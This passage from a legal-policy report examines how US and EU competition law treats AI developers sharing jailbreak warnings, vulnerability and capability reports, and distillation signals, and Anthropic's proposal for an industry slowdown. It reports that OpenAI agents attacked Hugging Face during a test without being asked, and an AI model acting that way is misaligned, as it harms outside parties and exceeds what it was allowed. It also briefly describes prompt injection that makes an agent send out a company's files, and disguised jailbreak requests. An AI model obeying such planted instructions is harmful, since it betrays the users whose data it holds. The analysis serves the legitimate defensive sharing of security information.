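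It is also unclear whether a recipient may pass a warning on to a government. None of the nine covered uses mentions it, and an incident in June 2026 showed how serious the consequences of telling a government can be. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak in Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 and promptly notified Anthropic. The matter escalated when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House on a call that was already scheduled. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, officials also received reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic did not immediately fix the weakness and disable access, and the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then cut off all public access.

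Anthropic considered the danger smaller than this response implied. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the technique had involved only routine defensive security work, and that a new filter now blocked it in more than 99% of cases. There is no public sign that Amazon used the Forum's channel to report the weakness, so the episode isn't evidence of how the agreement works, but it does show why a firm might hesitate to send a rival the details of an unrepaired flaw. If the agreement allows recipients to alert officials, the sender may lose control of its product within days. If it forbids them, a recipient that believes the public is in danger would have to either break the contract or withhold a warning.

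The Commerce Department's order also shows why Meserole asked Congress for guidance on export controls as well as antitrust law. American export rules can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. All six members employ researchers from many countries, so a firm receiving a detailed account of a dangerous capability might have to check its engineers' nationalities before letting them read it.

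## Checking the agreement against competition law

American courts have ruled on information exchanges between competitors since the 1920s, mostly in industries that sold simple goods such as timber and cardboard boxes. There is no known ruling on an exchange between AI developers, so the test for the March 2025 agreement comes from the older cases. A 2014 policy statement and a 2015 statutory exemption make some kinds of sharing legally safer than they would be under the cases alone.

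### Three cases on exchanging information

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes, which together accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the south-eastern United States, told each other on request the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. None had promised to stick to a price, the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51, and prices were drifting down. The Supreme Court still found a violation. The boxes were interchangeable and customers bought only what they needed, so a firm that knew a rival's price had little reason to go much lower. The Court concluded that the exchange had kept prices steadier than they would otherwise have been. An AI developer therefore can't defend an exchange just by pointing to falling prices and new competitors.

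*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) was a criminal case against plasterboard makers who telephoned each other to check the prices they were offering particular customers. The eight largest companies had about 94% of national sales. The Court said that exchanging information is not illegal in itself, since it can make a market work better, and that judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It described exchanges of current prices as the most dangerous kind. It also held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent, which can include knowing that higher prices would probably follow. Civil cases don't require that proof, so a safety engineer who shares information with good intentions is unlikely to go to prison but could still cause an expensive lawsuit.

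A federal appeals court worked these factors out in more detail in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies, which employed 80% to 90% of the industry's workforce, had exchanged data on the salaries of their managers, professionals and technical staff. An Exxon employee claimed that this held pay down, and the appeals court revived her case after the trial judge dismissed it. The court considered how concentrated the market was, how easily the companies could compare jobs, and whether the data were current or old, specific or pooled, and public or secret. The companies had discussed current and future salary budgets at meetings and had kept the data from their employees, who could have used them to bargain.

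Secrecy has also mattered in recent cases about software that recommends prices to competing sellers. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts ruled on such software within 11 months, and that in both cases the claim depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit revived the claims in one of these cases. A shared collection of jailbreaks also pools competitors' non-public information, although nobody uses it to set prices.

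### The same factors applied to six AI developers

Six firms are far fewer than the 18 in *Container* or the 14 in *Todd*, but market share matters more than the number of firms. The members' share depends on how a court would define the market. A plaintiff would probably count only leading models sold to American businesses, which would give the members most of the sales and leave SpaceXAI as the main outsider. The members would want to include models from China and Europe that customers can download and run themselves. Courts often spend years on this kind of question, and the trial judge in *Todd* had dismissed the case over it.

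Ownership ties make the market more concentrated than it would be if the Forum's six members were independent. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a post on the blog aicentral, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Google has also invested in Anthropic. Only Meta has no known ownership tie to another member. A firm that profits when its rival does well has less reason to undercut that rival, regardless of what information they share through the Forum.

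AI models are less alike than cardboard boxes. They differ in ability, speed and price, and their ranking changes every few months, which makes an unspoken understanding about prices hard to keep. An understanding about release dates would be easier to keep because every firm sees immediately when a rival launches.

The table compares the data in *Todd* with two kinds of message that the agreement seems to allow.

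| Factor | Salary data in *Todd* | Warning about a new jailbreak | Test result on an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Current and future | Current | Future, since the model is not on sale |
| Detail | Specific to jobs | Specific to one technique, sometimes to one firm's model | Specific to one product |
| Secrecy | Only the companies saw the data | Only members see it | Only members see it |
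| Subject | What the firms pay | How a safeguard fails | How good a rival's next product is |

The jailbreak warning looks about as suspicious as the salary data if judged only on how recent, detailed and secret it is. But a warning almost has to be all three to be useful. Its subject makes it safe, because knowing how a filter fails doesn't help a rival decide what to charge or when to launch. Sharing a test result on an unreleased model can't be defended this way, since quality is one of the main things developers compete on.

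If a plaintiff did show likely harm, the members couldn't count public safety as a separate benefit. In the leading case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider an argument that banning competitive bids kept engineers from skimping on safety. In November 2026, a U.S. Chamber of Commerce panellist cited the case and worried that agencies might start weighing other kinds of benefits against harm to competition.

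### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* appeared in April 2014, about 20 months before Congress passed the exemption. The agencies wrote it because lawyers had been warning companies off sharing information about attacks. It covers incident reports, alerts and two kinds of technical data:

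- indicators, such as a malicious web address or the fingerprint of a harmful file;
- threat signatures, which usually combine several indicators so that software can recognise an attack.

The agencies analysed this sharing under the rule of reason. They noted that companies almost always do it to protect networks, which is a valuable purpose, and that the information is usually very technical, unlike prices, output or business plans. They thought such a limited category of information was unlikely to help firms raise prices or reduce quality or innovation. They added that the analysis depends heavily on the facts and that a sharing scheme used as cover for price fixing would still be illegal.

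Their one precedent was a business review letter, the Justice Department's written answer on whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body for the energy industry, proposed that energy companies exchange best practices and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps later live data on attacks. This is close to what the Forum does. The department did not object, but it relied on EPRI's bans on discussing prices, purchasing and "future product innovation". Bill Baer, the head of the Antitrust Division in 2014, called sharing threat data an "antitrust no-brainer" in *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing* and repeated the same conditions.

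The Forum's third category is hard to reconcile with the ban on discussing future products, because a warning about an unreleased model describes a future product. EPRI's members were mostly electricity companies discussing attacks on their equipment, and they could describe every threat without mentioning products they planned to sell. AI developers often can't, because the danger may come from the product itself.

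The statement also does not cover biological or chemical risks, common thresholds for extra safeguards, or the timing of releases. A lawyer could fairly easily extend its reasoning to information about a jailbreak that draws out advice on pathogens, since that information is just as technical, but this would be an argument by analogy.

### The 2015 Act: an exemption with narrow definitions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015, offers much stronger protection than a policy statement. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private entities do not violate any antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", or help one another deal with a cybersecurity threat, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The Act's definition of antitrust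 laws includes the FTC Act and, broadly, state antitrust statutes. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* also requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing or receiving this information in line with the Act. An agency statement cannot do that, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, an attacker's reconnaissance, or the harm from an incident. A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or the like that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability in an information system, unless it damages someone else's system. The U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* records that a 2022 law replaced the Act's original definitions of these terms. The definitions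 now come from the Homeland Security Act, in nearly the same words.

Whether a jailbreak is an indicator depends on what it does. The Act defines security controls as protections for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information. A hidden instruction on a web page that makes an AI agent send out a company's files defeats such a control, so a warning about it is clearly covered. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen protects people outside the system. Bypassing that filter leaves the system running and its files secret, so a warning about it is less clearly covered.

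The case of Firm A, whose disguised requests got help with cyberattacks, falls in between. The jailbreak doesn't damage the model, but the model's output could damage other companies' networks, so Firm A could reasonably describe the technique as an attribute of a threat to those networks. It couldn't make that argument if the same disguise were used to obtain biological advice. Legal protection for sharing the same technique could therefore depend on the topic of the forbidden question.

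The Act also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, such as tricking a chatbot into telling rude jokes. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs. He added that the statute would benefit from updating, for instance to cover distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

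The exemption has several conditions. A sender must remove personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat, or have a technical tool that does so. A recipient must protect what it receives and obey any lawful restriction the sender has placed on its use. The condition on use fits the Forum's covered uses well, so a member that used a rival's threat indicators in a sales pitch would break a condition of the Act as well as a contract.

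The purpose limit is harder to meet, because some uses the agreement covers go beyond cybersecurity. Training a model to refuse questions about chemical weapons is a safety use under the agreement, but it doesn't protect an information system. Under another section, nothing in the Act permits price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists, or "information regarding future competitive planning". That last phrase would be a serious obstacle to bringing an unreleased model's test results within the exemption.

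### An exemption that runs out on 11 December

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term that ended on 30 September 2025. The Act lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again briefly in early 2026, and Congress then renewed it until the end of September, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The next stopgap spending law, which President Trump signed on 2 September, extended it until 11 December 2026 (National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) gives both dates). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that expiry date on 23 November. The exemption was therefore in force in the first week of December but due to expire within days.

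A longer renewal has wide support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants limits on how officials may press social media companies to remove posts. The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version doesn't, according to Tim Starks's CyberScoop article *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). The House text would also add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), but that wouldn't by itself make a jailbreak a threat indicator.

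If the Act lapses again, it will still protect sharing from before the expiry date. Messages sent during a gap would be assessed under the 2014 statement and the case law unless Congress restored the protection retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed after the first lapse. A lapse would probably change little for the Forum day to day, because sending technical threat data was low-risk before 2015. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" among existing participants, but he thought the uncertainty might have put off new organisations. That uncertainty could matter more to the Forum if it opened its channel to smaller developers with fewer lawyers.

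### Three categories against three bodies of law

The table sets the agreement's categories against the 2014 statement, the 2015 Act while it is in force, and the ordinary rule of reason.

| Category | 2014 statement | 2015 Act | Rule of reason alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Good fit: covers attackers' addresses, methods and signatures | Good fit: antitrust exemption and protection from lawsuits | Very low risk if the message leaves out customers |
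| Vulnerabilities | Good fit for ordinary security flaws; fits jailbreaks by analogy | Covers flaws that expose systems or data; arguable for jailbreaks that help cyberattacks; doubtful for those that only produce other harmful answers | Low risk if the message leaves out unreleased models and launch plans |
| Capabilities of concern | Poor fit: EPRI's bans covered talk of future product innovation | Mostly outside the definitions; no permission to share future competitive planning | Low risk for released models; real risk for unreleased ones |

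For typical messages, threats fit best and capabilities of concern fit worst. The Forum's definition of threats, which refers to unauthorised access to models and manipulation of them, closely resembles a definition of a cybersecurity threat that the agencies quoted in 2014. The drafters may well have had similar wording in mind.

The order can change with the details of a message, however. A member might warn that criminals stole a large customer's access key, and add the customer's name and monthly spending so that others can look for the same pattern. This is a threat report, but it contains information that competitors shouldn't exchange. Another member might report that its model, on sale for four months, can find a certain kind of software flaw. This is a capability of concern, but the message reveals very little competitively sensitive information because any rival could buy access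 and test the model.

Some capability reports can also be split. If an unreleased model finds a flaw in a widely used web browser, the developer can share the flaw under the Act as a security vulnerability, without mentioning which model found it. The Act does not cover the model's score on a hacking test. The developer would lose little by sharing the flaw and withholding the score, since rivals need to patch their browsers whatever they know about the model. Biology reports usually contain no equivalent flaw, which leaves developers with the test-method approach described for Firm B.

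The categories are a reasonable way to start sorting messages, but a reviewer should look more closely at any message about an identifiable customer or a product not yet on sale, whatever its category.

### Other ways to reduce the risk

Members that want more certainty than the statement and the Act provide could look to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint ventures for research and production. It dates from 1984 and took its present name in 1993. Its list of eligible activities includes collecting, exchanging and analysing research information, so parts of the Forum's work could plausibly qualify. Courts judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule. If the venture also notifies the Justice Department and the FTC, its liability is limited to actual damages, but only for conduct the notification covers.

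Holland & Knight describes the protection in such statutes as only partial. The research Act doesn't cover exchanges about costs, sales, prices or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need, and it doesn't cover most agreements that restrict how members market their products. The parties must file the notice within 90 days of signing the written agreement, and the government publishes their names and the venture's aims. The deadline for an agreement signed by March 2025 has passed. The members could probably start a new 90-day period by signing a revised agreement, which they might want to do anyway if they bring in other companies.

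A business review letter would address the Forum's own facts. The applicant describes a plan, and the Justice Department replies with its current enforcement intentions. The department considers only proposed conduct, so the Forum couldn't submit an agreement that has been running since 2025, but it could submit a change, such as a new protocol for reporting dangerous capabilities. The letter doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the department can later change its position. The department normally publishes both the request and the reply. The members might dislike that, but it would give outsiders their first look at the actual rules.

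Many worry that these letters take too long, and one Chamber panellist who favoured them stressed that they should be prompt. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects affecting public health within seven days of receiving the information they needed. A similar promise for AI safety would suit a new sharing protocol, but seven days is too long to wait before sending a single jailbreak warning.

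The FTC similarly gives advisory opinions on proposed conduct, which the Commission or its staff can later withdraw. The closest example is its staff's favourable answer to the money-transfer companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has been less welcoming towards AI companies. Mondaq quotes him as saying that combining an exemption with regulation, as some have proposed, "sure sounds like moat-digging". An exemption is a much larger request than an opinion on a warning system, so his remark doesn't show how he would treat the Forum.

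There is no public sign that the Forum has asked either agency for its view. This may be deliberate, since a lawyer who thinks an arrangement is legal has little to gain from a published answer with conditions attached.

### Guidelines withdrawn and not yet replaced

The 2014 statement relied heavily on general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would normally not challenge, such as collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. In 2023 the agencies had already withdrawn their older health-care statements, which contained the best-known numerical test for exchanging price and cost data. Under that test, an independent body should collect the figures, they should be more than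 three months old, and each published statistic should combine data from at least five firms, none with more than 25% of the total.

The numerical rules in the old health-care test don't help the Forum much. Six members would satisfy the minimum of five, and the Forum's staff could act as the independent collector if a court accepted them as independent. But a jailbreak warning can't wait three months, and an average of six different jailbreaks would be meaningless. The 2014 statement was more useful to firms because it approved a type of information instead of setting a minimum age for the data and a minimum number of participants.

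Ferguson complained that the withdrawal left businesses "in the dark". According to aicentral, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and closed the comment period in May. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division, said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He treated the existing guidance as still valid, which helps because nobody has published a formal explanation of its status without the guidelines it cites. He also said no company had contacted his office.

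There was no sign of new competition guidance by early December. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes. It came from a task force that Woodward helps to lead, so it could easily be mistaken for the update he had mentioned. Legal 500 notes that Trump has nominated Adam Candeub to lead the Antitrust Division, and a new head might have different priorities.

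### Article 101 in Europe

None of these American protections applies in the European Union, where all six members do business. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Mayer Brown notes that an exchange of information can be enough for enforcers there, without proof of a formal agreement.

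The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are stricter in some ways than the American approach. Under them, rivals shouldn't exchange information about future product characteristics that matter to consumers. A single disclosure can break the rules, and if a company receives a rival's plans and says nothing, the Commission will presume that it has taken them into account. A European engineer who found a launch date in a Forum message should therefore object in writing and report it to a lawyer, which is safer than quietly deleting it.

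Companies can defend an arrangement under Article 101(3) if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. Jailbreak warnings should meet these conditions fairly easily. A report on an unreleased model is harder to defend if the sender could have circulated a test without the model's score, because sharing the score may not have been indispensable.

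A 2021 case about diesel cars shows how the Commission treats technical cooperation that restricts competition. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had met to discuss systems that clean exhaust gases by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. The Commission concluded that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning emissions better than the law required, and it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the carmakers that it had no objection to some of their cooperation, including standardising the filler neck of the AdBlue tank.

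Common jailbreak scores are probably more like the filler neck. The rest of the case is relevant to the Forum's thresholds, because it shows that a shared standard can also harm safety by letting every firm stop at the minimum. A member should never have reason to think that adopting stronger safeguards than the others means going against the group.

### Cooperating where they compete

Critics of safety cooperation argue that AI developers cooperate in the same areas in which they compete. According to aicentral, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when a rival's model can reach the market. A security project can also give its members a commercial advantage, and aicentral gives the example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's separate programme for finding security flaws, whose members got access to a powerful model that the public couldn't use.

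This is a good description of the danger, but aicentral overstates what the labs have agreed. It describes "mutual obligation" and coordinated capability thresholds, but the Forum members' published biosafety thresholds use different baselines, and nothing public obliges a member to follow another's. The argument also applies much better to some kinds of information than to others. Developers compete on security, but not by keeping each other's models vulnerable. Few customers would lose if a developer warned its rivals about a jailbreak, but customers might well lose if it told its rivals how strong its next model was.

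Defenders reply that narrow technical sharing is already lawful. Mondaq's review of officials' comments broadly supports that view, and most of the Chamber's panel rejected a special exemption, though many thought guidance would help. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Much of that debate is about a broader request. AI companies have also sought protection for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

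The reply is convincing for threats and for most vulnerabilities, where the cases, the 2014 statement and, while it remains in force, the 2015 Act all support it. For capabilities of concern, it assumes that the sharing is narrow and technical, which is the point in dispute when the information describes a future product. Publishing the agreement's rules for that category or obtaining a business review letter on a new protocol would help settle the dispute.

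## Two disputed cases: model copying and agreements to slow down

It is fairly easy to judge that AI developers can legally share a jailbreak warning but not a launch date. In 2026 they cooperated, or proposed to cooperate, on two subjects whose legality is harder to judge. One is the copying of their models, where sharing information protects both the public and the members' income. The other is a joint slowdown in development, which its supporters want for safety reasons but which would directly limit competition.

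### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A "student" model trained this way can gain much of the ability of a stronger "teacher", often at far lower cost than building a model from scratch. Developers regularly distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They are concerned about adversarial distillation, which is done on a large scale and breaks their terms of service.

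Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. The story, which the Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, cited people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part and pointed to an earlier memo telling Congress that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Bloomberg did not report whether Amazon, Meta or Microsoft were also sharing information, or whether the exchange fell under the March 2025 agreement.

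The public evidence of harm is incomplete. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through distillation, and Google has reported an increase in attempts to extract its models. But when Bloomberg's story appeared, the three American companies had not yet shown how much Chinese progress depended on distillation. They could count suspicious requests, but those counts measure how often others try to copy a model, not how much the copies gain from it.

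### Safety and prices in the same measure

The safety argument against distillation is that it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. A student model can learn biology from its teacher's answers without learning which questions to refuse. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), his written evidence to the House subcommittee, the Forum's director warned that foreign rivals could advance faster and pass the results to state-linked attackers, and that criminals could use copied models released openly without safeguards. He also claimed that any effort to secure American critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation. That is probably too strong, since replacing old software at a water plant helps against attackers whatever model they use.

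Bloomberg also discussed prices, which Meserole did not. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them cheaply, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely on customers paying for access. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. If the Forum's members stop a copier, they may block a cheap competitor as well as a dangerous model.

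Some developers' rules allow outsiders to distil their models for products that do not compete with them. The same training run can therefore be allowed or forbidden depending on whether the resulting product competes with the developer's, even though a non-competing product could lack the same safeguards. A lawyer for the copier would use this to argue that the rule protects sales more than safety.

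### Does copying count as a "threat"?

The agreement covers threats aimed at gaining unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulating them. Whether distillation qualifies depends partly on how the copier gained access. In 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude. If one of them opened accounts under false names, that would fit the definition well, because Anthropic had refused it access.

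A company that signs up under its own name, pays its bills and then trains on the answers is a weaker fit. It had permission to use the model but broke a condition on how it could use the outputs, which is closer to a breach of contract than to a break-in. It hasn't obviously manipulated the model either, because it may have asked ordinary questions. Members could still argue that its conduct "relates to" a threat, the looser test for what they may share, but that would stretch a category the Forum presents as a security measure.

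The 2015 Act is no easier to apply. Its exclusion for breaches of consumer terms of service may not apply to a copier that buys access through a business account. Even then, a member would have to identify a security control the copier defeated. Evidence of false identities or attempts to evade request limits would help the member's case, but a breach of the rule against training competing models would probably not be enough.

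Motive is also an issue, because threat detection is a covered use only if it is "solely" for safety and security purposes. Safety training can improve a product as a side effect, but a member that acts against distillation may do so mainly for commercial benefit. Its claim to be acting within the agreement would be stronger if it could show that it also pursued copiers who posed a safety risk but no commercial one.

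### Detecting copiers and refusing to serve them

Two old Supreme Court cases set most of the relevant legal limits. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers guaranteed contractors a price for the cement needed on a specific building job, and they shared information about contractors who cheated by ordering far more than the job required. They also circulated lists of customers who were behind on their bills. The Court found no violation, noting that the government had not shown any agreement about how members would use the credit lists.

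*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) is closer to distillation because it was about copying. Dress designers were losing sales to cheap imitations, so their guild organised a boycott of shops that stocked the copies. It sent inspectors into shops and circulated the names of retailers who would not cooperate. The Court upheld the FTC's order against the guild, holding that the designers could not combine to restrain trade even if copying a dress had been unlawful in every state.

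AI developers have a stronger reason than the dressmakers, since a copied dress can't help anyone attack a power station. But the 1941 case makes it risky to treat the unfairness of copying as a justification for joint punishment. The cases suggest roughly how a lawyer would rank the steps that members might take:

| Step | Invented example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share an attack signature | Hundreds of new accounts send near-identical questions and ask for step-by-step reasoning | Low, since the message is technical and names no customer |
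| Share links between fake accounts | Several accounts use the same network address or payment card | Low, if the sender removes unrelated personal data |
| Name a suspected copier | A company's accounts match the signature | Moderate, since rivals learn who buys from whom |
| Act alone on a warning | Each member checks its own logs and decides whether to close an account | Low, though simultaneous closures would invite questions |
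| Agree to refuse a customer | Every member bans any company that one member reports | High, as a joint refusal to supply |
| Agree to limit the product | All members hide their models' reasoning or cap customers' requests | High, as a joint decision about quality or output |

Sharing names is the hardest of these cases. A developer that receives only a signature can search its own logs and find the copier, if the copier is there. It then acts on evidence about its own customer, which is much easier to defend than acting on a rival's accusation. A name may still be necessary when the copier changes its methods often or spreads its requests so thinly over several developers that none sees enough to recognise the pattern. The sender could then send the name only to the members' fraud teams and state that each recipient must make its own decision.

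A wrong accusation would also do more harm to the accused customer if every member acted on it. A university that sends a model a million similar questions for a research project might appear to be copying it. If one developer closes its account, the university can go to another, but if six do so together, it may lose access to most of the leading models. Having each member investigate separately protects innocent customers as well as the members' legal position.

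According to Hindustan Times, sharing on distillation remained limited because the companies weren't sure what existing antitrust guidance allowed. When Meserole asked the subcommittee for clear guidance two months later, he added in a footnote that guidance on adversarial distillation "would be especially valuable". He also wanted clarity on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to government agencies.

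This is a reasonable request, because the 2014 statement reassured companies about sharing technical data on attacks but doesn't directly address customers who log in, pay and break a contract. New guidance could address them in a page or two. It could let members share signatures and evidence of false identities, let them name a company only when a signature would not be enough, and require them to decide separately whom to serve. The agencies wouldn't have to decide whether distillation is mainly a safety problem or a commercial one, because the same conditions would apply either way.

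### Amodei's request for a waiver

People were discussing a joint slowdown before anyone asked for legal protection. Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. The subject became much more prominent on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a proposal for the whole industry.

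In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress was accelerating. And in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable group with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

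His plan had three parts:

1. Each developer would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the coordination between developers raises a serious question under Section 1. According to Holland & Knight, developers might agree that a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass certain tests before they develop or deploy it further. They might also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Each would be a pacing agreement, one that slows or caps the development or release of more capable models.

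Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging". According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would not clearly cover an agreement resulting from those conversations, so six executives could have permission to discuss a limit on computing power and still break the law by adopting it.

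His argument that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" would also be awkward in court. The concern makes sense, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. But the fear of losing customers also pushes companies to improve their products, and Section 1 exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to remove that pressure.

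### What the other companies said

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the same day. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on outside evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither man had fully endorsed the plan, which seems right, since Altman's commitment was one that each company can carry out alone and Musk made none.

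The companies disagreed about whether they needed legal protection. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start work. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety and that OpenAI had been working on it with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Amodei sought only a narrow waiver, but on 7 October Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

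FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made his "moat-digging" remark on 15 September at Georgetown University in Washington. He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. He meant that regulation could keep new competitors out while an antitrust exemption let the incumbents stop competing with each other. President Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

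### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions.

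The plaintiffs allege that most of the coordination took place on 12 September but that it began earlier. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they rely on a July statement signed by senior employees of several AI labs. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

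The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide by itself to delay a model for safety, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or exemptions. They object to the "shortcut" of replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. Most antitrust lawyers agree with them on this point.

They will find it harder to prove an agreement. Endorsing an essay is different from promising to act on it, and none of the public replies included a date, a limit or a way of checking compliance. Amodei's request for a waiver also suggests he thought coordination had not yet begun. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege enough facts to suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own.

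Public statements can help prove an agreement, though. In a 1990 case about petrol prices, the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a jury to consider whether oil companies had used public price announcements to coordinate. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint safety work may interest the plaintiffs more than the 12 September posts, because it refers to private discussions whose content they don't know.

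The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. Anthropic has released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, since the essay appeared. That doesn't disprove a slowdown, because they claim only that progress will be slower than it would have been under competition. But nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been, and a judge may doubt that subscribers suffered harm within six days.

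By 19 September, none of the four companies had responded publicly to the allegations. The suit was still a proposed class action, so a judge had yet to decide whether the four plaintiffs could represent the rest of the class.

### Why safety is not a defence

If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement, the companies would argue that slower development is safer. The main obstacle to that argument is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, and the society defended this as a safety rule.

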